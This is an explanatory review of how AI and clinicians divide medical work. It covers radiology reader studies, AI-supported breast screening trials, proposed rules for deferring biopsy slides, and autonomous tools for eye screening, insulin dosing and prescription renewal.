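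This is good evidence for case allocation, at least in theory, but it provides little evidence about the AI-first and doctor-first models, which the experiment didn't include. Nobody tested the calculated policy with real radiologists, who might read differently if they knew they were seeing only the doubtful X-rays. The calculation also considers each finding separately, whereas a radiologist looks at the whole image.

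Two of the researchers later tested this kind of division in a different field. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. If an AI's probabilities are accurate, the answers it rates 95% likely will be right 95% of the time. People who saw such confident predictions were right less often than that, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best design therefore let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. Hiding those predictions made no detectable difference.

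A second round of the experiment tested five designs, and each performed within 1.6 percentage points of the result predicted from the first round. Unlike the radiologists, people who had to make every decision themselves did significantly better with the AI's prediction than without it. The researchers also estimated that with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still receive a substantial share of the statements, but the combined system would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate may not carry over to radiology, because fact-checkers have no equivalent of a patient's history that the AI has not seen.

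### Other readers, and a working hospital

The experiment is mainly evidence of trusting AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of the opposite error by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they took to be a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often, so the study shows how far radiologists can be misled but doesn't measure how often they are. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays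 followed wrong AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

More recent reader studies have had mixed results on whether working alongside AI helps. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a dangerous bowel blockage on children's X-rays. The AI caught 82% of cases. The radiologists caught 50% without it and 48% with it, so they apparently dismissed many of its correct detections. But the share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 93% with AI, and the largest gain was for a radiologist who had been raising many false alarms. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found that radiologists scored scans about as consistently with AI as without it.

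By contrast, *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* found that radiologists using AI detected more cancer that had spread to the liver, and worked faster, without raising more false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, found that readers of X-rays generally did better with AI, and that the share of abnormalities they caught rose by 3.6 to 13 percentage points. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* disagrees with Rajpurkar and Topol, concluding that the value lies in collaboration and that AI works best as a second reader.

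The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. A reader who has missed a small fracture can look again at the area the AI marks and see it. The fracture review found the clearest gains among people with little experience of such images. A second look may not settle whether a hazy patch counts as an opacity, because that is a matter of degree. If so, separate roles would suit some kinds of image much better than others.

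*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US health system as it introduced software that looks for clots in the lungs, using 117,063 scans. The software moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it reported one.

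Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot yet tell which, because disagreeing with the software is not the same as making an error. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. Some radiologists still rejected half of the reported clots after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them, so the effect of an alert varied widely with the radiologist on duty.

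### What a clean division might lose

An image is often hard to interpret without the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. An AI that clears or reports images without the history cannot make this distinction. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists are more accurate when they have the history.

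As with the D-dimer test, a patient's history affects how much to rely on a "normal" result. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees clinical AI at the company Radiology Partners, makes this point in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled figures in which clot-detecting software catches 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of scans without one. If 5% of patients have a clot, about 7 in every 1,000 scans that the software clears will contain one. If 30% have a clot, about 56 in 1,000 will. Criteria for delegating scans to software that are acceptable for low-risk patients could be dangerous for patients whose doctors strongly suspect a clot.

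Rajpurkar and Topol accept much of this. According to Carey, they wrote that work requiring clinical judgement and the integration of context remains best suited to people, which is a reason for the doctor-first model. They also think AI must get much better at handling context before hospitals can widely use the AI-first model. But in the experiment, when the AI was confident that an X-ray showed no abnormality, it agreed more closely with the expert panel than radiologists using its help did, even though the panel had the patient's history and the AI did not. In those cases, the missing context reduced accuracy less than the radiologists' mistakes in using AI.

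A radiologist who handles only selected steps or selected patients may also lose sight of the full case or the full range of patients. In the AI-first model, she might never learn what the summary left out. Under case allocation, she would see mostly abnormal and doubtful images and get less practice at recognising the normal range, which is a form of deskilling. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* adds that radiologists also advise other doctors, and that this work cannot be reduced to a simple transaction. If the breathless man's doctor telephones about an X-ray that AI cleared, the radiologist who answers will not have seen it.

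Rajpurkar and Topol reply that no hospital has to use one model all the time. In RSNA's example, the trauma centre switches to the doctor-first model when teaching trainees. This would preserve some practice, but it does not help with the telephone call unless the radiologist opens the image and reads it afresh.

The most fundamental objection to separating the jobs is that radiologists could instead learn to use AI properly. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Orenstein that studies in which AI alone beats experts using AI show the need for training. He still thinks the combination is better than either alone, though he would let AI work unsupervised in some screening, where an image is almost certainly normal. Kottler would give radiologists confidence scores and information about the data behind each tool.

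For training, the radiologists in the experiment watched a video, studied the AI's track record, saw its predictions for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. Some could also earn a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. This short training was not enough, but the radiologists did not get months of feedback on when they had been right to overrule the AI.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the experiment. Across 15 findings, radiologists made correct yes-or-no judgements 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from AI. This suggests a possible aim for training, which might teach radiologists to judge their own accuracy better. However, the association is modest, and in several narrower analyses it could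 have been chance. It also cannot show that such training would make radiologists better at using AI.

Changing how predictions are displayed might also help. Since uncertain predictions caused the harm, a hospital could show radiologists only the confident ones. In the fact-checking study, a signal with three levels worked about as well as an exact probability. However, radiologists might learn to draw conclusions when no prediction is shown, so the display would need its own test.

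Rajpurkar has conceded that the case for separation may not last. About three months before the editorial, he told Orenstein that the evidence on bias came from fairly narrow tools, and that systems that look for many conditions at once might work with radiologists in new ways. He co-founded a company, a2z Radiology AI, that is developing such systems. CheXpert was several years old when the experiment first appeared in 2023.

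He and Topol therefore call for pilot programmes in working hospitals that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies still test algorithms alone rather than with radiologists in a clinical workflow. Breast screening trials come closest to testing case allocation. A pilot of the other two models would need to compare separate roles with radiologists who see the AI's reading, because a comparison with radiologists who have no AI would not show whether any benefit came from separating the roles.

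They also want AI systems to be clinically certified, perhaps by independent bodies, in addition to FDA review. The FDA would continue to oversee safety, while the certifiers would examine how a system performs in a hospital's routine work. Certification matters more when AI and radiologists work separately. A radiologist who reads alongside AI can catch some of its mistakes, but when AI clears an X-ray alone, the patient depends on whoever tested the system and set the threshold.

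## Breast screening and bowel biopsies: sorting cases between AI and doctors

Breast screening has produced some of the largest tests of division by case, the arrangement that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer. In the Swedish and German programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently, and they find cancer in only about five or six women per thousand. Radiologists therefore spend most of their time confirming that images are normal, and many programmes are short of radiologists. AI could reduce this work by selecting which mammograms need a second reader, or by clearing some without a radiologist reading them.

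### MASAI: one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see every score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 to 10.

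A radiologist still looks at every image and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The AI's only independent decision is whether a second radiologist also looks at the image.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. A computer assigned each woman to AI-supported or standard reading after the radiographer had taken her mammogram. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists who read the image did. Once 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked that AI-supported screening was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, the minimum they considered safe. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard reading.

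*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

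| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
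| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial's main purpose was to show that less reading would not lead to many more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly meets their standard, but the apparent fall could easily be due to chance.

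The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening can become more sensitive by catching cancers that would have caused symptoms within two years or by catching ones that would have come to light much later or never. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, judging by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so may be cancers that the next round of screening would have found. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

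An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considered overdiagnosis the less likely explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a cancer that would never cause trouble would probably also be small and confined to the breast. The next screening round would be more informative, because if AI had simply found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer in that round.

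The trial cannot show which part of the system helped radiologists find more cancers, since the AI group had the risk scores, the marks and the sorting rule together. The marks are a likely reason, because removing a second reader cannot reveal a cancer.

The sorting also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that installed the update would send more of these cancers to two readers, even if its sorting rule stayed the same. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

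### Clearing images that nobody reads

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, describe a 2023 proposal by Smith and colleagues to let AI clear some of the chest X-rays that UK general practitioners request. The software would report an X-ray by itself if it was highly confident that the image was normal, and the hospital's usual readers would report the rest. A patient with a normal X-ray can still be ill. The breathless man, for example, could have a clear X-ray and a clot in his lung, so his doctor would still need to know what the automated report had not ruled out.

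Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a method called decision referral, which also uses AI to look for cancers that a radiologist has missed. The software gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with two thresholds:

1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the software classes the mammogram as normal and fills in a normal report.
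2. If the score is between the thresholds, a radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing any prediction.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the radiologist again reads it without a prediction. If she calls it normal, the software shows a warning and she reconsiders. Leibig and colleagues call this the safety net.

The delay is meant to limit automation bias.

Leibig and colleagues simulated decision referral on past mammograms from two German screening sites whose images they had not used to train the software. AI alone caught 84.6% of the cancers and raised more false alarms than the average radiologist, who caught 87.2%. With decision referral, 89.8% of the cancers were caught, false alarms fell, and the software cleared 63% of the mammograms. The combination did better than either alone because AI was very accurate on the mammograms it was confident about and left the rest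 to the radiologist.

The lower threshold determines how much work the method saves. A stricter setting cleared 44.5% of the mammograms and caught 91.0% of the cancers, while a looser one cleared 73.8% and caught 88.3%.

The researchers in this study assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning, right or wrong. No radiologist saw a warning during the study. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

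CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, is a simpler rule. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the AI makes a prediction and calculates its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the prediction stands, whether it is normal or abnormal. Otherwise the AI defers, and a clinician decides without its help. A mammogram that the AI confidently classed as cancer would therefore count as suspicious before any radiologist had looked at it. Under decision referral, a radiologist would read it first and could reject the AI's warning.

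### What would happen to 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and two radiologists working normally would find 60 cancers. At the main setting Leibig and colleagues used, the software clears about 6,300 of the women. They set the lower threshold so that the software would pick up 97% of cancers, which means about 2 of the 60 women with cancer are among those it clears.

| Who reads the mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
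| --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 52 | 8 |
| One radiologist with decision referral | 54 | 6, including 2 that AI cleared |
| Two radiologists | 60 | 0 |

Clearing mammograms can only lose cancers, so the improvement over one radiologist comes entirely from the safety net.

The table shows two radiologists missing no cancers because the test data included only cancers that double reading had found. In practice, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German double reading found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. At that rate, about 26 more of the 10,000 women would develop an interval cancer. Not all of these are reading errors, as *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains, because some cancers grow quickly after the screening and others do not show on a mammogram.

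If AI clears a woman who later develops an interval cancer, it does no worse than the two radiologists, who would also have cleared her. But if neither radiologist reads the mammograms that AI clears, the programme misses the 2 cancers that double reading would have found. In return, it saves up to 12,600 readings. Gommers, quoted in AJMC (2026) on the MASAI results, suggested that easing radiologists' workload might also shorten patients' waiting times.

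### PRAIM: decision referral in German clinics

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which tested decision referral on 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged some mammograms as normal and issued safety-net warnings, but radiologists still read every mammogram.

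After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about as many women with AI as without it. The safety net led to 204 of the diagnoses. As in MASAI, part of the increase was in situ cancer (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), for which overdiagnosis is a particular concern. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

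PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI-supported software, and some used it for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusted for the readers and for AI's classification. Their checks suggest that the adjustment worked, but MASAI avoids the problem by assigning participants at random.

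AI tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them. This is about 1 per 10,000 women screened, compared with 2 in the example above. The true rate could be higher, because radiologists may have missed some cancers too. Per 10,000 mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers in the AI group and 2.3 in the group without AI. This difference could be due to chance, since there were so few cancers, or to which mammograms radiologists chose to read with AI. It could also be due to automation bias, if the tag made radiologists look less carefully. Follow-up for interval cancers should help show how many cancers both AI and radiologists missed.

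Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This is encouraging, but in both PRAIM and MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

Leaving out the tagged mammograms would have reduced the number radiologists read in the AI group by 59%, but their reading time by only about 46%, because they spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 67 seconds on any other.

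A clinic that stopped reading cleared mammograms would also struggle to notice if the software got worse. At PRAIM's rate, 1,000 cleared mammograms would contain 0.17 detectable cancers on average. A radiologist who rechecked 1,000 of them would find no cancers about 85% of the time, and would still find none about 70% of the time if the software missed twice as many. The clinic would have to rely mainly on counting interval cancers, which can take two years to appear.

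### Three pathways and six factors

Jia and colleagues think that all these methods sort cases on too little information. They propose delegation criteria that send each case down one of three pathways:

- **AI only:** the AI's prediction is final.
- **Clinician only:** the AI gives no prediction.
- **Clinician and AI together:** the clinician sees the prediction and makes the decision.

Their criteria draw on six factors, which they apply to bowel biopsies, the small tissue samples that doctors take from the large bowel.

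| Factor | What developers and clinicians must settle | Example from bowel biopsies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of task | Is the task suitable, and which images and patients does it cover? | Slides of colon or rectum tissue from adults |
| Clinical context | What matters about the patient that AI cannot take into account? | A past transplant |
| Criticality of the decision | Which results would do the most harm if they were wrong? | A missed cancer |
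| AI confidence score | Does the score show reliably when AI is right? | A pathologist reviews every uncertain result |
| Failure modes of AI | Which cases does AI tend to get wrong? | Possibly spirochetosis, an infection that barely changes the tissue |
| Failure modes of humans | Where do clinicians tend to go wrong? | Grading abnormal cells in a polyp |

The type of task comes first, because Jia and colleagues consider some work unsuitable for this approach. One example is intensive care, where patients' conditions vary widely and treatment needs constant adjustment. If the task is suitable, the team weighs the other five factors together.

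### One slide through COBIx

Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30% to 40% of these biopsies are normal. The COBIx software classifies them from digital slide images.

Suppose a 48-year-old woman sees her doctor about a change in her bowel habits. A specialist examines her bowel with an endoscope (a camera on a flexible tube), sees nothing abnormal and takes a biopsy. The laboratory makes a slide with the standard stain and scans it.

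The criteria first exclude patients whom COBIx cannot assess. If the woman had received a stem-cell transplant, she might have graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. COBIx has not learned to recognise this disease because it is too rare, so her slide would go straight to a pathologist. The same would happen if her doctor suspected a disease that COBIx was known to miss.

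COBIx then checks the slide itself. It rejects images that are out of focus, slides with folded tissue, and samples that contain too little colon tissue or include any from elsewhere, and a pathologist reads these.

If the slide passes, COBIx outlines the glands, cell nuclei and other structures, and measures features that pathologists use to recognise disease. A neural network uses these features to class the slide as normal or as one of four abnormal types, depending on whether the abnormality is a growth such as a tumour and whether it is urgent. A slide counts as abnormal even if only a small area of it is cancerous.

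A pathologist reviews every slide that COBIx classes as abnormal with high confidence, starting with the urgent cases and with the prediction displayed. The pathologist also reads the slides that COBIx cannot class with high confidence, and can ask to see the prediction. This woman's slide is classed as normal with high confidence, so the system compares it with the endoscopy report. The report is also normal, so COBIx issues the result without a pathologist seeing the slide. If the specialist had recorded an inflamed patch, the two findings would conflict and the slide would go to a pathologist.

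The comparison with the endoscopy is a sensible safeguard against missing a tumour or inflammation that the specialist could see. It protects much less well against missing microscopic colitis, which causes watery diarrhoea although the bowel usually looks normal through the endoscope. Doctors often take biopsies from normal-looking bowel to find this disease. The criteria could require a pathologist to review the biopsies of every patient with long-lasting diarrhoea, but COBIx would then clear fewer slides.

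Jia and colleagues present this as a possible workflow and have not tested it on patients. Three of the eight researchers have ties to the company Histofy, which two of them co-founded.

### Why a confidence score is not enough

According to Jia and colleagues, neural networks tend to produce confidence scores that are too high, and researchers have not agreed on the best way to calculate them. An image unlike anything in the training data should get a low score but may not. Still, correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones, so Jia and colleagues keep the score as one factor among several.

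Even if a score is accurate on average across many patients, a normal result is more likely to be wrong in those who were more likely to be ill beforehand, as with the software that looks for lung clots. This is why the criteria should include the endoscopy.

A confidence score also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be. This is Jia and colleagues' main objection to CoDoC, which lets AI decide any case it is confident about, even when the decision is important enough to need a person. They criticise the chest X-ray proposal for using AI only to clear normal images, which wastes its ability to spot abnormalities that people miss.

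### Approving the rule and answering for it

By 2025, software was already screening for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the photographs, so Jia and colleagues went too far when they wrote that year that regulators had not approved any device for autonomous use. But they are right that a sorting rule raises new questions for a regulator. A manufacturer can specify what COBIx does with a slide, but each hospital has its own way of getting an endoscopy report to the laboratory. Jia and colleagues expect manufacturers and hospitals to write the criteria together, and want regulators to permit changes after approval. They suggest building on draft FDA guidance that lets a manufacturer describe in advance the changes it plans and how it will assess them. They also advise reviewing the criteria whenever the AI is updated, which is good advice, as the two versions of Transpara show.

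They also want evidence that accuracy rises with the confidence score, and long-term follow-up to check that no group of patients does systematically worse. Regulators would also need to watch for deskilling, which could lead pathologists to overdiagnose disease, and check that trainees still see enough of the simple cases they usually learn from.

Jia and colleagues worry about clinicians becoming "liability sinks", people who absorb all the liability for harm that an AI system largely caused. A pathologist who must approve every prediction without understanding how COBIx reached it risks becoming one. Under their proposal, she would not be involved in the AI-only cases, and in the shared cases she would have more information about the prediction. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could move to clinicians whom the manufacturer employs to audit the cleared cases.

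Protecting the pathologist does not settle who answers to a patient whose cancerous biopsy COBIx cleared. The error might come from the software, a threshold the hospital set too low, or an endoscopy report someone entered incorrectly. Whoever writes the criteria could at least record who is responsible for each of these before the system is used on patients.

### What clinicians infer when AI withholds an answer

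Researchers who simulate deferral usually assume that clinicians will judge deferred cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians and written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), any combination of them or none. The clinicians chose a treatment for each condition they thought was present.

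Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all of the AI's predictions or to have selective prediction, which withholds predictions that are unlikely to help. In place of a withheld prediction, clinicians read that "the model defers to you". They first had to confirm that this message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted that the patient had the condition.

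The researchers already knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, because a real system would make mistakes. The table covers the conditions for which they would withhold the AI's prediction.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
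| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions undid some of the harm from wrong advice. Clinicians gave about as many unnecessary treatments as they had without AI, and their remaining loss of accuracy could be due to chance. But they still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, about as many as when they saw the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 31% without AI. Many clinicians apparently took a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition.

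Suppose the breathless man's doctor sees low scores for pneumonia and COPD, and "the model defers to you" for heart failure. She should conclude nothing about heart failure from that message. If she takes it as a sign that his heart is fine, he may not get the drug that would clear the fluid from his lungs.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Clinicians may have misread deferral as a negative result, despite the check on their understanding, or the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The group that had used it also included more doctors and older clinicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

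The experiment has some weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, and clinicians answering an online survey may take less care than they would with a patient. It also tested a harder situation than most of the sorting rules create, because clinicians saw some predictions for a patient but not others. Under CoDoC, clinicians see no predictions for a deferred case. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier study of a wildlife conservation task in which withholding the whole prediction did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

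Even so, a pathologist who receives a slide from COBIx may wonder why it was sent to her. A message such as "the slide is out of focus" or "the endoscopy was abnormal" would leave her less to guess than a deferral with no reason given. A hospital could use past cases to test whether such messages would also prevent missed diagnoses, before any patient depended on them.

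## Retinal screening, insulin doses and repeat prescriptions: one limited decision handed over

In the large breast screening studies, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the COBIx workflow for bowel biopsies remains a proposal. Other companies designed the three systems below so that their answers take effect without a clinician judging the case. Each system decides one limited question, and people handle the rest of the patient's care.

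| System | What the software decides | Answers it can give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | Does this person with diabetes have more than mild diabetic eye disease? | See an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months |
| UpDoc | How much insulin should this patient take until the next adjustment? | A dose within the clinician's limits, or an instruction to get help |
| Doctronic | Should this patient get another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed? | Renew it, or pass the request to a doctor |

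Clinics can already use LumineticsCore and UpDoc in this way. As of August 2026, Doctronic did not yet work this way, despite headlines about AI prescribing without doctors, because a doctor still approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

### Eye screening: refer or rescreen

High blood sugar can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but people often notice nothing until it is advanced. Doctors therefore advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations, but many never have one.

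Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded the company IDx in 2010 to bring automated screening into ordinary clinics. According to the American Medical Association's *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, the FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 and the university's health system began using it that June. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, later renamed the product LumineticsCore. The permitted uses and the underlying AI stayed the same, according to *LumineticsCore™ (Formerly IDx-DR)'s New Look Adds a Human Touch to Technology*.

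Clinic staff photograph each retina twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The software checks picture quality and prompts staff to retake the pictures if they are too poor. It then looks for specific signs of damage, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into one result. If this indicates more than mild retinopathy, the patient gets a referral to a specialist. Otherwise, the advice is to screen again in 12 months. Patients whose eyes the staff cannot photograph well enough also need to see a specialist.

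The FDA authorised the system for people aged 22 or over with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It advised clinics not to use the system on pregnant patients, because retinopathy can worsen quickly during pregnancy. It also excluded people who need to see a specialist whatever the photographs show: those with blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of vision, and those who have had surgery, laser treatment or injections in the eye.

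The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 patients at ten sites. IDx-DR caught 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, judged against experts' grading of more detailed images. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease, the software would refer 87 of those 100 and miss 13 at the trial's rates. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease. Specialists would see 171 people instead of 1,000, and about half of those visits would be unnecessary.

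The 13 can be screened again a year later, but they have to come back, and the software has to detect the faint signs it missed the first time. The trial measured detection at a single visit, so it could not show how many referred patients reached a specialist. Digital Diagnostics' *Closing the Care Gap* (2025), a brochure for clinics, advertises that existing staff can run the system, that results are ready during the visit and that no specialist needs to read the images again. These are advantages where there is no eye doctor nearby, but a brochure is poor evidence that patients keep their sight.

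A clinic could find out more by counting its own completed referrals and by sending a specialist some of the patients whom the software cleared. Examining these patients would be more informative than rechecking cleared mammograms, because missed disease is much more common among them. In the example, 200 such examinations would find about three missed cases.

LumineticsCore checks only for diabetic damage. A specialist looking for retinopathy might also notice optic nerve damage from glaucoma, or early macular degeneration in an older patient. "Screen again in 12 months" can therefore be the correct result for a woman who is going blind from glaucoma, and she may well take it to mean that her eyes are fine. The FDA warned in 2018 that patients would still need complete eye examinations at 40 and 60, and whenever they had symptoms. She loses a chance of an early diagnosis only if she would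 otherwise have seen a specialist, or if the result puts her off making an appointment.

Her primary care doctor probably cannot read a photograph of a retina, so holding him responsible for the software's reading of it would be odd. IDx appears to have accepted this. Imaging Technology News reports that the company thought it could be liable if a doctor followed a wrong result and a patient was harmed, and that it bought insurance to cover such injuries. Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* welcomes the American Medical Association's view that autonomous AI comes with a responsibility to manage liability.

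Buying insurance is still some way from promising to compensate every patient whose disease the software misses. It also seems unlikely that the maker would answer for a clinic that screened a pregnant patient against instructions or forgot to send a referral. (Who is liable under general law is a separate subject.)

### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin usually begin on a low dose and raise it in small steps until their morning blood glucose reaches a target. The rule for each step is simple, but appointments may be weeks apart, so reaching the right dose can take months.

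In a randomised trial published in 2023, patients reported their blood sugar readings to a voice-based AI that adjusted their insulin dose. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it in the usual way. The second median is not exact because at least half of that group had not reached their optimal dose when the trial ended at eight weeks. The trial had only 32 patients, far too few to detect rare harms. Some of the benefit could also have come from adjusting the dose more often, which a nurse could do by telephone.

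Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* traces UpDoc to this trial at Stanford. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 and that the company announced the clearance the following June.

In the insulin-dosing app that FDA (2025) describes, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose and what should happen if glucose is too high or too low. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken, by typing or talking to the app, which replies with a dose. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

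Suppose a woman takes 20 units a night and her morning readings average 170 mg/dL, against a target of 80 to 130. Her doctor's plan raises the dose by 10% every three days, so the app tells her to take 22 units. If she later reports a low reading, the app can reduce the dose the next day or tell her to eat something sweet. If she reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention, without trying to interpret the symptom. Repeated reductions also trigger a review by her clinician.

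Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, each change to the insulin dose can be no more than 20%. This limits the effect of a single mistake, but repeated mistakes can still add up. Four 20% increases roughly double the dose (1.2⁴ is about 2.07), which takes less than two weeks if the plan allows one every three days. The maximum dose the clinician enters at the start is therefore the more important limit, and setting it carelessly removes much of the protection.

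The fixed algorithm also depends on how accurately the language model records what the patient says. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the app records 180, the algorithm will calculate the dose correctly but from the wrong reading. UpDoc can take readings directly from a glucose meter, which avoids this mistake, but the patient still has to report symptoms.

UpDoc is for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* rules out its use in type 1. The agency cleared it because it was similar enough to an earlier insulin calculator, d-Nav, and because the company had tested the software and shown that patients and clinicians could use it safely. The company did no clinical testing for the application, so the 2023 trial supports the general idea, but its 15-day figure is not a result for UpDoc itself.

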